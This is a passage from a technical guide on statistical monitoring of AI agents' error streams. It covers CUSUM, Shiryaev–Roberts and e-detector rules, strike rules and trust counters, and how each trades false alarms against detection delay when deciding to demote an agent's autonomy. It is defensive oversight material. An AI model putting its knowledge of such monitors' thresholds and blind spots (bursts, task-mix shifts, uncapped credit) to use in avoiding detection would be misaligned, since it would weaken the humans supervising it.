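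Some supervisors may find it easier to choose an acceptable risk of a false alarm over a fixed period than to choose an ARL. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, argue that clinicians do, and set the threshold by simulation. Their method works as follows for an agent that will complete 1,000 tasks before its next scheduled review, if the supervisor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in that time.

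1. Simulate a large number of healthy error streams, each 1,000 tasks long. (Hubig and colleagues used 100,000.)
2. Run the CUSUM on each stream without a threshold.
3. Record the highest value that S reaches in each stream.
4. Set h at the value that 95% of these maxima do not exceed.

A 5% risk of a false alarm in 1,000 tasks corresponds to an ARL of about 19,500 tasks, for which the two formulas give a detection delay of about 70 tasks. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) includes the same kind of calculation for a hospital with one operation a day, where a 5% risk over a year corresponds to an ARL of about 7,100 patients.

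A short period makes the risk easier to control but leaves little time to detect a change. Hubig and colleagues simulated hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 relevant patients a year. Most of the charts for the smallest hospitals raised no alarm within the year even when care had deteriorated. An agent that handles a rare kind of task a few times a month would pose the same difficulty.

Whichever method they use, the supervisor may not hit a target ARL exactly, because S can take only certain values. With weights of +19 and −1, every threshold from 1 to 19 gives the first-error rule, with an ARL of 50 tasks, and a threshold of 20 gives 207. A supervisor who wants at least 800 tasks between false alarms has to accept 935, because a threshold of 38 gives only about 766. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) looked for the smallest ARL above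 500 for various pairs of rates, and most of the ARLs it found were between 500 and 600. For a rise from 10% to 90%, no threshold gave an ARL between 400 and 800.

### Rules that use the probability of a change

CUSUM's optimality concerns the worst case, and it requires no opinion about when the agent is likely to degrade. A supervisor who does have one can use a rule that Albert Shiryaev developed in the early 1960s. It assumes that a healthy agent has the same small chance ρ of degrading before each task, and tracks the probability that it has already done so. After every task, the supervisor updates a number R, which starts at zero:

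new R = (1 + old R) × likelihood ratio / (1 − ρ).

The added 1 allows for a change just before the latest task. The probability that the agent has degraded is R/(R + 1/ρ), and the supervisor raises the alarm when this probability passes a chosen limit.

Suppose ρ is one in 1,000. During a long run of successes, the probability that the agent has degraded settles at about 1.1% rather than zero, because the agent may have degraded only a few tasks ago and not failed yet. Four consecutive failures then raise it to 6%, 24%, 61% and 89%, slightly more than with a fixed starting probability of 1%. After a risky update, the supervisor can start R above zero, for example at 250 for a 20% chance that the agent has already degraded.

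With a limit of 90%, at most one alarm in ten is false if ρ and the two failure rates are correct. Shiryaev proved that when the limit makes the false-alarm probability exactly equal to the level the supervisor allows, no other rule that stays within that level has a shorter average delay.

An ARL doesn't limit the probability that an individual alarm is false. With h = 58 and an agent that degrades once per 1,000 tasks on average, about 18% of CUSUM alarms are false. With the same chart and ARL, about 69% are false if the agent degrades only once per 10,000 tasks. The share of false alarms therefore depends on ρ, the probability that the agent degrades before a given task, which supervisors rarely know well. That probability also isn't constant for an agent that degrades mainly after updates.

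The Shiryaev–Roberts rule removes ρ by letting it shrink to zero. After each task, the supervisor adds 1 to R, multiplies the result by 5 for a failure or 0.918 for a success, and raises the alarm if R has reached a limit A. In the 60-task log used earlier to compare the charts, R is 249 after the failure at task 45, 489 after task 58 and about 2,250 after task 60. With A = 1,000, the supervisor would therefore raise the alarm at task 60, the same task as with a CUSUM with h = 39.

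The limit A can be chosen without solving any equations because the ARL is always at least A. For a healthy agent the likelihood ratio averages 1, so R grows by an average of 1 per task. The mean of R at the alarm therefore equals the mean number of tasks before the alarm, and R is at least A at that point. A limit of 4,500 thus guarantees an average of at least 4,500 tasks between false alarms. The actual ARL is somewhat higher because R jumps past the limit.

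Pollak and Tartakovsky proved in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) that this procedure has the shortest average detection delay for a given average run length (ARL) to false alarm when the change comes in the distant future. In this setting, the supervisor restarts the chart after every false alarm, and there may be many before the agent degrades. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky suggest this setting for problems such as detecting attacks on computer networks, where the need for fast detection justifies frequent false alarms.

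*Beyond boundaries* reports a numerical comparison in which CUSUM was faster on average at detecting changes soon after the start of monitoring, and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster for later ones. CUSUM therefore suits the first weeks after an update, while Shiryaev–Roberts is slightly better for an agent that has run unchanged for months. When false alarms are rare, each tenfold increase in the ARL adds about 27 tasks to the time either method takes to detect the rise in the error rate from 2% to 10%.

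## How strike rules, trust counters and rolling windows compare

Frameworks for managing AI agents rarely use a CUSUM. Most propose a simpler trigger for demotion, such as too many errors in a period, several errors in a row, or a trust score that falls too low. These triggers are also change detectors, so a supervisor can calculate how often they raise false alarms and how long they take to detect a change, then compare them with a CUSUM.

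### Demotion triggers in published frameworks

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) describes a framework for teams that delegate work to AI at four levels of autonomy. A team moves a type of task down a level as soon as it finds one critical error, when the error rate has exceeded a limit for two consecutive cycles, or when it has too few people to check the output. Any member can also order a demotion without approval. Bara has not tested the framework in the field and says its limits still need calibration.

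In Weber and Taneja's proposed scheme, an agent automatically loses its autonomy for a skill when its correction rate in the latest window of outputs exceeds a limit, or when requests differ too much from those it has handled before. They chose a rate so that ordinary noise would not repeatedly promote and demote the agent. Their small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, tested whether another way of generating answers restored quality after the topics changed, but it did not test the demotion rule.

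*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system already in service that repairs faults in Microsoft's cloud network. The system demotes an agent for one category of incident if the failure rate in that category exceeds a limit within a time window. If the overall failure rate spikes, the whole system can fall back to giving advice. Malik gives no limits for these "circuit breakers" and no record of how they performed, but reports that agents resolve more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help.

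Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, propose demoting a coding agent when one of several metrics passes its limit, either in real work or in a regression run, which repeats earlier tasks. One metric is the share of code-changing episodes that end with no check after the last edit, which they estimate at 23.4% in 45 real working sessions. Their prototype records evidence but can't yet tell whether a check passed or failed, and they have not built the part that would enforce a demotion.

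A regression run can catch a bad update before the agent does any real work. But repeating old tasks won't reveal that users have begun to send a new kind of request, so the supervisor still needs to monitor the error stream.

### Blocks, strikes and rolling windows

None of these publications reports how often its rule would demote a healthy agent. To estimate this for Bara's two-cycle rule, suppose that each cycle contains 50 tasks and the limit is 5%, so three failures exceed it. A healthy agent with a 2% failure rate would exceed the limit in 7.8% of cycles, and a degraded agent with a 10% failure rate would exceed it in 88.8%.

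If one bad block triggered a demotion, a healthy agent would last an average of 1/0.078, or about 12.8 blocks (640 tasks), and a degraded agent would last 1.13 blocks (56 tasks). If the rule requires two bad blocks in a row and each is bad with probability a, the average is (1 + a)/a² blocks, or about 8,800 tasks for a healthy agent and 120 for a degraded one.

The table compares these rules with others that count to three. The last column estimates the delay of a CUSUM with the same ARL. These estimates use the two approximate formulas from the previous section and can be a task or two too low.

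| Rule | Tasks to a false alarm | Detection delay (tasks) | CUSUM delay at the same ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third failure, however long ago the others were | 150 | 30 | 18 |
| Three failures in the last 50 tasks, checked after every task | 340 | 31 | 25 |
| Three or more failures in a block of 50 | 640 | 56 | 31 |
| Three failures in the last 21 tasks, checked after every task | 1,080 | 39 | 37 |
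| Two bad blocks of 50 in a row | 8,800 | 120 | 61 |
| Three failures in a row | 127,550 | 1,110 | 92 |

The single-block rule is worse than a CUSUM with h = 39, which has a longer ARL (935 tasks instead of 640) and detects the change sooner (after 36 tasks instead of 56). The block rule is slow because it signals only at the end of the block, even if the third failure came early.

Requiring a second bad block before demotion makes false alarms about 14 times rarer but more than doubles the delay. A degraded agent makes about 10 extra errors before the two-block rule demotes it, compared with about five under a CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate. A CUSUM with h = 58 raises a false alarm every 4,500 tasks on average, about twice as often as the two-block rule, and detects the change in 54 tasks.

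Bara's other trigger, a single critical error, applies the first-error rule to a much rarer event. If a healthy agent makes one critical error per 10,000 tasks, the trigger demotes it about that often, and no rule based on critical errors alone can react sooner. The rule makes sense here because one critical error may do more harm than a needless demotion.

A rolling window of the right length does almost as well as a CUSUM. Three failures within 21 tasks is one of the patterns that trigger the CUSUM with h = 39. Used alone as a strike rule, it has a detection delay only about two tasks longer than that of a CUSUM with the same ARL. A window of 50 tasks is less efficient because it treats three failures spread over 50 tasks the same as three close together, although a healthy agent produces the spread-out pattern far more often.

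Windows measured in hours or days, like those in Malik's system, have another problem. The number of tasks in them varies, so the same percentage limit can be strict in one window and lax in another. With a limit of 5%:

- if the window contains 10 tasks, one failure exceeds the limit, and a healthy agent triggers the alarm in 18% of windows
- with 50 tasks it takes three failures, which happens in 8% of windows
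- with 200 tasks it takes 11 failures, which happens in about one window in 400.

An agent would therefore lose autonomy most often in the categories it handles least. A supervisor can avoid this by setting the window's length as a number of tasks.

### Two failures close together

The informal rule "demote the agent if it fails twice in quick succession" is a CUSUM with a low threshold. As the section on control charts showed, weights of +19 and −1 with h = 20 raise the alarm when two failures occur within 20 tasks. For any window of w tasks, each failure adds w − 1 points, each success subtracts one, the total can't fall below zero, and the alarm comes at w points. After a failure, w − 1 successes return the total to zero, and any failure before then raises the alarm.

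When the supervisor chooses a window, they also set how many successes cancel one failure, which determines the degraded error rate the rule suits best. The table gives that degraded rate for a baseline error rate of 2%.

| Two failures within | Successes that cancel one failure | Degraded rate the rule suits | Tasks to a false alarm | Delay at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks (in a row) | 1 | 98% | 2,550 | 110 |
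| 10 tasks | 9 | 26% | 350 | 26 |
| 20 tasks | 19 | 10% | 207 | 22 |
| 50 tasks | 49 | None | 130 | 20 |

The 50-task rule isn't suited to detecting any degraded error rate, because its points balance out on average for a healthy agent, which averages exactly 49 successes per failure.

Two failures in a row is the best trigger for an agent that suddenly fails 98% of its tasks. But this rule takes 110 tasks to detect a rise in the failure rate to 10%, compared with about 47 for a CUSUM with the same ARL, so a supervisor who relies on it may miss a smaller decline.

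### Counters that add and subtract equal points

Many trust scores add a point for each success and subtract one for each failure. Zhou and colleagues studied how such counters handle stored answers that are out of date because the underlying facts changed. Among the systems they examined, ExpeL starts each stored item at two points, adds or subtracts one per vote, and deletes the item at zero. ACE counts helpful and harmful uses and flags an item once the harmful uses equal or outnumber the helpful ones.

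A counter with a maximum value is a CUSUM turned upside down. Suppose an agent's trust score can't exceed 100, and the agent is demoted at 97. The gap between the score and 100 grows by one with each failure, shrinks by one with each success and can't go below zero, so it is a CUSUM with equal weights and a threshold of three.

Zhou and colleagues show that every rule of this kind is the ideal CUSUM for one particular change, which they call its implied alternative. The supervisor can find it by rescaling the weights into likelihood ratios, which must average 1 for a healthy agent. With equal weights and a baseline error rate of 2%, each failure must multiply the odds that the agent has degraded by 49 and each success must divide them by 49, since 0.02 × 49 + 0.98/49 = 1. The implied degraded error rate is then 0.02 × 49 = 98%. In general, a counter with equal weights is ideal for detecting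 a change after which the agent fails as often as a healthy one succeeds.

The delay depends on what the lost points do on average after the change. Let A be the ARL. With equal weights, there are three cases:

- If the agent now fails more than half its tasks, the lost points climb steadily and the delay grows like ln A.
- If it fails exactly half, they wander up and down without a trend and the delay grows like (ln A)².
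- If it fails less than half, they tend back to zero, and only an unlucky run of failures raises the alarm. The delay then grows like a power of A.

In the last case, the exponent is ln((1 − p1)/p1) / ln((1 − p0)/p0). For a rise from 2% to 10%, it is ln 9/ln 49, or about 0.56. Making false alarms 10 times rarer therefore multiplies the delay by almost four, but it adds only 27 tasks to the delay of a CUSUM with the right weights.

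Zhou and colleagues also give an exact formula for the run length. In the running example, detection with equal weights quickly becomes uselessly slow as the loss allowed before demotion grows. If demotion comes after a net loss of three points, a healthy agent is falsely demoted every 125,000 tasks on average, and a degraded one completes about 1,020 tasks before it is demoted. A well-tuned CUSUM with the same ARL would detect the degradation in about 92 tasks. A supervisor who set the limit at 90 out of 100 to be cautious would wait almost five billion tasks for the degraded agent to be demoted.

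In their example of a rise from 5% to 25%, the best weight for a failure is ln 5 / ln(0.95/0.75), or about seven times the weight of a success. At one false alarm per 160,000 uses, equal weights take 232 uses to detect this rise, while weights of +7 for a failure and −1 for a success take 41. At one false alarm per 3 million uses, equal weights take 716 uses and the +7 and −1 weights take 54.

The weights do not have to be exact. In the running example, the lost points rise for a degraded agent and fall for a healthy one whenever a failure weighs between nine and 49 times as much as a success. The best weight is about 19. When false alarms are very rare, a weight of 12 makes the delay about 50% longer, and 30 makes it about 36% longer. Zhou and colleagues show that if the supervisor knows only a range for the degraded rate, tuning the weights to the lower end of that range gives the best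 worst-case delay when false alarms are rare.

### Scores without a maximum

ExpeL and ACE put no cap on their counters, so past successes can offset many later failures. After 980 successes and 20 failures, an agent's counter is at 960. If the agent then begins to fail 60% of its tasks, the counter falls by an average of 0.2 points per task and takes about 4,800 tasks to reach zero.

If the agent's failure rate rises only to 10%, its balance still grows by eight points every 10 tasks. Zhou and colleagues' formulas give at least an 80% chance that ACE's rule would never flag such an agent, and at least a 98% chance that ExpeL's would never remove it. These figures assume the agent was degraded from the start, and any credit from earlier good work raises them.

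Some designers let the score fade with time so that past successes count for less, but this can penalise rarely used skills. One memory system that Zhou and colleagues examined reduces its confidence in a stored item by 0.1% at every query. An item that never fails but serves only 1% of queries would be retired after about four uses on average, because the score measures how recently the agent used an item more than how well the item works.

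Other designs lower trust more after a failure than they raise it after a success. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a security layer that gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, and an anomaly, such as a request that the security layer refuses, removes 30% of the score. Three anomalies in a row reduce the starting score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses permission to write after the second and all its permissions after the third. In tests of 23 settings, agents lost all their permissions after between one and 10 anomalies, and the legitimate request in each trial still went through.

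How much the score penalizes a healthy agent depends on how common anomalies are in ordinary work. After a drop from 1 to 0.7, an agent needs 69 normal outcomes to regain half the loss. If every task failure counted as an anomaly and the score kept running without intervention, it would average about 0.62 for a healthy agent with a 2% failure rate and 0.23 for an agent with a 10% rate. The score separates the two agents well on average, but one more failure would take the healthy agent from 0.62 to 0.43, close to the level at which it could lose write permission. The default settings therefore suit anomalies that are much rarer than ordinary errors.

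### Tests on stale memories

Zhou and colleagues tested ExpeL's and ACE's rules on questions that take two to four steps to answer from a knowledge base. They used five open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters. Each stored memory was a table of answers to one type of question. During each simulated stream of 200,000 questions, they edited facts so that some tables became wrong, and checked a random tenth of the answers.

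The comparison replayed the same 156 stale memories with the same checks under each rule. The trust counters had an advantage because they started without credit from the trial period.

| Rule | Stale memories still in use at the end | Mean uses before removal | Outdated answers per memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL-style counter | 50% | 4,069 | 1,359 |
| ACE-style counter | 47% | 3,949 | 1,346 |
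| Likelihood-ratio CUSUM | 2% | 67 | 38.5 |

The means count at most 10,000 uses per memory, so they understate the delays for memories that stayed in use longer. The counters were about 60 times slower than the CUSUM. The 156 cases are not independent, because edits to one fact can affect several memories at once. Even in intervals that allow for this, the ratio for the ExpeL-style counter is roughly 40 to 90.

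This gap probably comes mostly from the missing cap and less from the equal weights. The edits usually broke a memory almost completely, with average failure rates of 75% to 90% afterwards, and equal weights can work at such rates. When Zhou and colleagues tested a capped counter with equal weights, it needed about four to six times as many uses as the CUSUM to detect a stale memory.

A further test isolated the effect of the weights by using smaller changes. In 217 cases, the failure rate of a memory rose from about 7% to 33% on average. In theory, a failure should count as much as 4.8 successes for a change of this size. At one false alarm per 10,000 uses, a weight of seven was the best of those tried. Equal weights took about 1.5 times as long to detect the change, and a weight of 25 took about twice as long. Equal weights therefore slow detection moderately for a change of this size at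 this false alarm rate, but slow it seriously when false alarms have to be much rarer.

More stale answers did not always mean lower accuracy. Across the five models, the counters gave 7 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as Zhou and colleagues' full system, but their accuracy was clearly lower on only one model. The full system tested each memory before using it, while the counters used memories immediately and so answered more questions from them. On a history of real edits to Wikidata, where most changes were small, the counters gave three times as many stale answers as one version of the system but were 3.5 percentage points more accurate. Caution can lower accuracy when the alternative to a slightly outdated memory is a weak model reasoning from scratch. Demoting an agent can do the same when the people who would take over also make mistakes.

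These experiments tested stored memories, and whole agents may degrade differently. The checks were also exact, whereas most supervisors rely on imperfect reviewers or judges. When Zhou and colleagues reversed 20% of the verdicts at random, memories needed almost four times as many checks to pass the initial test, and accuracy fell from about 44% to 28%. They also simplified ExpeL and ACE by giving each checked use one vote, while in the original systems a language model decides how to vote.

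### The case for simple rules

A slower rule may be the better choice if people understand it and follow it. In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026) argue this for telecom networks, where one company's agents use another company's tools. Their proposed trust score starts at 100 and loses points for each kind of bad evidence. An operator can see that leaving the permitted area lowered the score by 15 points, an auditor can check the sum, and a new kind of evidence only adds another term. Sharma et al. acknowledge that a more complex model could account for links between kinds of evidence, but companies that share a score must agree on how to calculate it.

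A score that is easy to read can still behave unexpectedly. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a tool comes under closer monitoring when its score falls below 70. The penalty for frequent anomalies has a weight of 0.2 and a maximum of 100, so it can remove at most 20 points. A tool could therefore misbehave constantly and still score 80 unless another penalty also applied. A supervisor would find this gap by running the score on an invented error stream before using it. Sharma and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrative and have tested the design only in simulation.

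They also require a tool to spend 24 hours under closer monitoring before it loses permission to make changes, so that a brief disturbance can pass. A trusted tool moves down only one level at a time, even if its score collapses. Bara's framework instead demotes immediately after one critical error. The 24-hour wait prevents some false alarms, but an agent that completes 100 tasks a day at a 10% failure rate would fail about 10 more times during it.

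A simple rule is also harder to get around. If the limit is three failures in 21 tasks, everyone can see when the agent has reached it, and a manager under pressure can't easily argue that the statistical model behind the alarm was wrong. Bara expects some teams to ignore the framework under pressure, which is a reason to prefer a rule people can apply without software.

A supervisor who wants a simple rule does not have to give up much speed. A CUSUM with weights of +19 for a failure and −1 for a success is a points system that people can keep by hand. If that is still too abstract, the rolling window of 21 tasks is a close substitute at these failure rates. But the window needs a new length if the baseline or degraded rate changes, and whoever chooses it should calculate the ARL and the delay first.

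## Allowing for mixed tasks, clustered errors and unknown rates

The calculations so far assume that a healthy agent fails every task with the same known probability, that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, and that the error stream records only the agent's own work. None of these assumptions holds for real agents. A supervisor who ignores this will usually get more false alarms than planned, and may miss a real decline.

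### When the agent gets harder tasks

Suppose an agent fails 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If a tenth of its tasks are hard, its overall failure rate is 1.9%. If users start sending more hard tasks, so that half are hard, the rate rises to 5.5%, although the agent hasn't changed. A CUSUM with weights of +19 and −1 and h = 39 then raises an alarm every 97 tasks on average, instead of every 1,070.

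A change in the task mix can also hide a decline in performance. If both failure rates rise by half, to 1.5% and 15%, while the share of hard tasks falls from 10% to 3%, the overall rate stays at 1.9%.

The supervisor can tell a change in the mix of tasks from a change in the agent by comparing failure rates within each kind of task. The simplest way to do this is to keep a separate chart for each kind, but this slows detection for the rarer kinds. If one task in 10 is hard, and a chart needs 36 hard tasks to detect a change, the agent must do about 360 tasks in total before the change is detected. Each additional chart also adds false alarms.

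### Weighing each task by its difficulty

A risk-adjusted CUSUM keeps all the tasks on one chart. Stefan Steiner and colleagues developed it for heart surgery, where some patients are much more likely to die than others. The supervisor first predicts a failure rate p for each task, assuming a healthy agent, then chooses an odds ratio R, the factor by which a decline would multiply the odds of failure. If the healthy agent's failure rate on a task is p, the degraded agent's rate is Rp/(1 − p + Rp), and the weights are

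failure: ln(R/(1 − p + Rp))

success: ln(1/(1 − p + Rp)).

These are the same log-likelihood ratios as before, but they now vary by task. A rise from 2% to 10% corresponds to an odds ratio of 5.4, so R = 5 is close to the running example.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure rate, healthy | 1% | 10% |
| Failure rate if the odds are five times higher | 4.8% | 35.7% |
| Weight of a failure | +1.57 | +1.27 |
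| Weight of a success | −0.04 | −0.34 |
| Successes that cancel one failure | 40 | 3.8 |
| Average evidence per task after the decline | 0.038 | 0.238 |

A failure on a hard task adds slightly less to the sum than a failure on an easy one, while a success on a hard task subtracts almost nine times as much as a success on an easy one. If the agent is healthy, the sum tends to fall on both kinds of task, so a harder mix of tasks no longer pushes it upward.

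The predicted rate can be the agent's past failure rate on that kind of task. With more data, the supervisor can fit a logistic regression, which models the log odds of failure as a weighted sum of the task's features. In the surgical model that Gombay and colleagues use, the log odds of death are −3.68 + 0.077 × the patient's risk score, so predicted mortality is 2.5% at a score of 0 and 35% at a score of 40.

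The features should be things the supervisor knows before the agent starts, such as the kind of request or the tools the task requires. The number of steps the agent took is a bad choice because a degraded agent may take more steps, and the model would then classify its tasks as hard and discount its failures.

A poor prediction model slows detection. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) simulated patients with a risk factor whose effect depended on a second factor. A chart that ignored this interaction took an average of 177 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, and one that allowed for it took 123. When there was no interaction, both took about 152, so the more flexible model caused almost no extra delay. But that model was fitted to 1,000 baseline outcomes, and a new agent may have far fewer.

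### Why one threshold doesn't suit every mix

Risk adjustment corrects the weights, but a smaller problem remains. The false alarm rate at a given threshold still depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks, because a hard task moves the sum further in both directions. If a threshold gives one false alarm per 5,000 tasks when a tenth of them are hard, then by a standard approximation it gives about one per 2,000 when half are hard.

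The remedy is a threshold that varies with the tasks the agent receives. Zhang and Woodall proposed such limits for the risk-adjusted CUSUM in 2015. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, use a version that works roughly as follows:

1. Simulate many healthy error streams for the tasks that the agent has actually received, with each task failing at its predicted rate.
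2. Run the chart on every simulated stream.
3. After each batch of tasks, set the threshold so that a fixed small share of the remaining streams exceeds it.
4. Discard those streams, compare the agent's own sum with the threshold, and continue.

To target one false alarm per 5,000 tasks, a supervisor who updates the threshold every 50 tasks would set it so that 1% of the remaining streams exceed it each time. The method doesn't require a forecast of the future mix of tasks. Feng and colleagues used batches of 10 and found that batching had a negligible effect on the detection delay.

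### Errors that come in bursts

An outage in a shared tool can make every task fail for 10 minutes, and a misunderstanding early in a session can spoil the rest of it. The chart counts each failure as separate evidence, so three in a row multiply the odds of degradation by 125, even if a single timeout caused all three.

Suppose a healthy agent still fails 2% of its tasks, but always in bursts of three, with one burst per 150 tasks on average. With h = 39, the first burst raises the alarm, so the ARL falls from 935 tasks to 150. With h = 58, one burst brings the sum to 57, and the next raises the alarm if it begins before 57 successes have passed, so the ARL falls from about 4,500 tasks to about 620. Longer bursts cause false alarms at higher thresholds, since 10 failures in a row would raise the alarm at any threshold up to 190.

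The supervisor can look for bursts in the baseline record. If failures are independent and occur at a rate of 2%, about 2% of them should come immediately after another failure. In the example, two-thirds do. Bursts also make the number of failures per block of 50 tasks vary more than the binomial distribution predicts.

One remedy for clustered errors is to count incidents instead of failures, recording all errors with the same cause, or from the same session, as a single 1. This loses no information about a decline if the decline would make bursts more frequent but not longer. In that case, once a burst has begun, the next failure is equally likely for a healthy and a degraded agent, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should get zero weight.

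The supervisor needs a new baseline rate and threshold for the pooled record. The pooling rule should also be fixed in advance. Otherwise the supervisor can easily explain away a real decline by finding a common cause for every awkward group of failures. The supervisor should also track the number of failures per incident, because an agent may get worse at recovering from errors without making initial errors more often.

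Even with pooling, the chart detects shifts more slowly than it appeared to when every failure counted. If bursts of three failures become five times as frequent, the pooled record gives about a third as much evidence per task as independent failures would for a similar rise. Detection therefore takes about three times as long at the same ARL.

The other remedy is to keep the record as it is and set the threshold from real logs. Li and colleagues draw random samples from the baseline record, run the chart on each, and adjust the threshold until the average run length reaches its target. They draw patients one at a time, which would break up an agent's bursts, so the supervisor should draw whole days or sessions instead. This works only if the baseline record is long enough to contain typical outages. If the threshold comes from a 500-task trial with no outage, the chart will cross it at the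 first outage.

### When people step in

Human intervention can change the measured error rate too. Feng and colleagues studied this problem in medicine, where it is called performativity. When a model predicts that a patient is at high risk, doctors are more likely to give preventive treatment, which changes the outcome the model predicted. Researchers can still check the predictions against the outcomes of untreated patients, but most of those patients are low-risk.

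The same thing happens when a supervisor takes over tasks that look risky. In the earlier example, if a person handles every hard task, the agent's recorded failure rate is 1%. If the person comes to trust the agent and lets it do the hard tasks, the rate rises to 1.9% even though the agent hasn't changed. And if the agent gets much worse at hard tasks while a person is still handling them, the recorded rate won't change.

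In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, doctors began to rely more heavily on the predictions after the 200th patient. A CUSUM of the overall error rate among untreated patients then raised far more false alarms than intended, while a chart that checked for changes in outcomes at each level of predicted risk kept false alarms to the 10% target.

Trust also delayed detection when the model's predictions deteriorated most for high-risk patients, because few of those patients remained untreated. Feng and colleagues tried giving more weight to the kinds of patient who were rarely left untreated, but even with the exact probabilities of treatment, the weighted chart never detected the decline in the high-trust setting. Trust made little difference when the predictions deteriorated for both the highest- and lowest-risk patients.

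Monitoring at each level of predicted risk works if the decision to intervene depends only on the predicted risk and other recorded factors, or if unrecorded factors bias the results by a constant amount. The second condition fails if people change how they intervene. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, doctors changed their behaviour exactly when the model began to deteriorate, and the chance of detection dropped by 30%. They consider this unlikely because the doctors would have to know when the decline began. It seems more plausible with an agent, since a supervisor who senses that something is wrong may start taking over the doubtful tasks straight away.

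A supervisor can have the agent propose an action and grade the proposal before anyone corrects it, whereas a doctor can't observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. If every graded proposal goes into the error stream, the reviewer's corrections no longer distort the stream. This doesn't help with tasks the agent never attempts, so the supervisor could also give the agent a random share of the hard tasks and check the results before they take effect.

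### When the baseline rate is unknown

The 500-task trial described earlier estimated the baseline rate at between about 1.1% and 3.6%. With h = 39, a CUSUM designed for a baseline of 2% has an ARL of about 4,700 tasks if the true rate is 1.1%, but only about 230 if it is 3.6%. The trial therefore leaves the false alarm rate uncertain by a factor of about 20.

A self-starting chart estimates the baseline as it goes, so it doesn't need a separate trial. After each task, the chart in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* splits the record at every possible point and applies Fisher's exact test to the two parts. Suppose an agent has failed four of its first 100 tasks, three of them in the last 20. If the failures fell at random among the 100 tasks, at least three would land in the last 20 only 2.4% of the time. This probability depends on the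 number of failures but not on the agent's true failure rate, so the test doesn't need a known baseline.

A result of 2.4% isn't enough for an alarm, because the chart tests many splits after every task. The paper finds suitable thresholds by simulating a million streams with a failure rate of 50%, which is the least favourable case. At lower rates, false alarms are rarer than planned, but detection is slower as a result. A chart designed for an ARL of 500 had an ARL of about 530 to 590 at a failure rate of 10%, and about 970 to 1,040 at 1%.

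A self-starting chart also needs a period of normal performance from which to estimate the baseline failure rate. An agent with a 2% failure rate fails on average once in 50 tasks, so a chart that starts 50 tasks before a decline has very little data for that estimate. If the agent was already degraded at the first task, the chart has no change to detect.

### When the size of the decline is unknown or it comes slowly

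The analyst chooses the degraded failure rate to design for, and the actual rate may rise by less. The table shows the average time to an alarm at other failure rates for a CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 2% to 10%, with h = 58. The middle three figures are approximate.

| Actual failure rate | Tasks until an alarm |
|---|---|
| 2% (healthy) | 4,500 |
| 3% | 1,040 |
| 4% | 410 |
| 5% | 220 |
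| 10% | 54 |

A supervisor can run parallel charts designed for different error rates and act on the first alarm. The benefit here is small. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 4%, with the same ARL, would detect that rise after about 320 tasks instead of 410, but two charts can raise up to twice as many false alarms as one. If the supervisor compensates by setting each chart's ARL to 9,000 tasks, the chart designed for 4% takes about 400 tasks, and the one designed for 10% takes about eight tasks longer than before. Because the charts often raise false alarms together, a somewhat lower ARL would be enough, and the added delay would be smaller. Parallel charts are more useful when the possible declines cover a wider range.

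Another chart, described in Gombay and colleagues, doesn't require specifying a degraded rate. It adds up the differences between actual and expected outcomes, each divided by its standard deviation. At a baseline failure rate of 2%, a failure adds 7.0 and a success subtracts 0.14. The chart raises an alarm when the sum has risen far enough above an earlier low point. Setting this threshold at about 71 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm in 1,000 tasks. If the failure rate increases to 10%, the chart takes about 120 tasks to raise an alarm, compared with about 70 for a CUSUM designed for that increase.

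A CUSUM is designed for sudden changes, but it can still detect a slow decline in performance. If the failure rate rises by one percentage point every 1,000 tasks, the chart in the table typically raises an alarm after a little over 1,000 tasks, when the rate has just passed 3%. Feng and colleagues found that gradual declines took longer to detect than sudden ones, but their ranking of the methods stayed the same.

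### Building an e-detector by hand

An e-detector guarantees a minimum ARL under weaker assumptions. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, define it as a running statistic that, while the process is healthy, has a mean at stopping no larger than the mean number of observations so far. This must hold for any stopping rule.

To build one, the supervisor chooses a ceiling p0 for the healthy failure rate, a number λ between 0 and 1/p0, and a threshold A.

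1. Start M at zero.
2. After each task, calculate e = 1 + λ(X − p0), where X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.
3. Replace M with (1 + M) × e.
4. Raise an alarm if M is at least A.

With p0 = 2% and λ = 4, a failure gives e = 4.92 and a success gives e = 0.92. During a long run of successes, M settles at 11.5. Consecutive failures then raise it quickly:

| Failures in a row | M |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 |
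| 1 | 61.5 |
| 2 | 308 |
| 3 | 1,518 |
| 4 | 7,472 |

With A = 4,500, the fourth failure raises the alarm. A good choice for λ is (p1 − p0)/(p0(1 − p0)), which is 4.08 for a degraded rate of 10%. With this λ, e equals the likelihood ratio, which is 5 for a failure and 0.918 for a success, and the e-detector is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule described earlier.

The supervisor now only has to assume that the next task's failure probability, given everything that has happened so far, is at most p0. Then e has a mean of at most 1, so M grows by at most 1 per task on average. This is enough to guarantee an ARL of at least A, as with the Shiryaev–Roberts limit.

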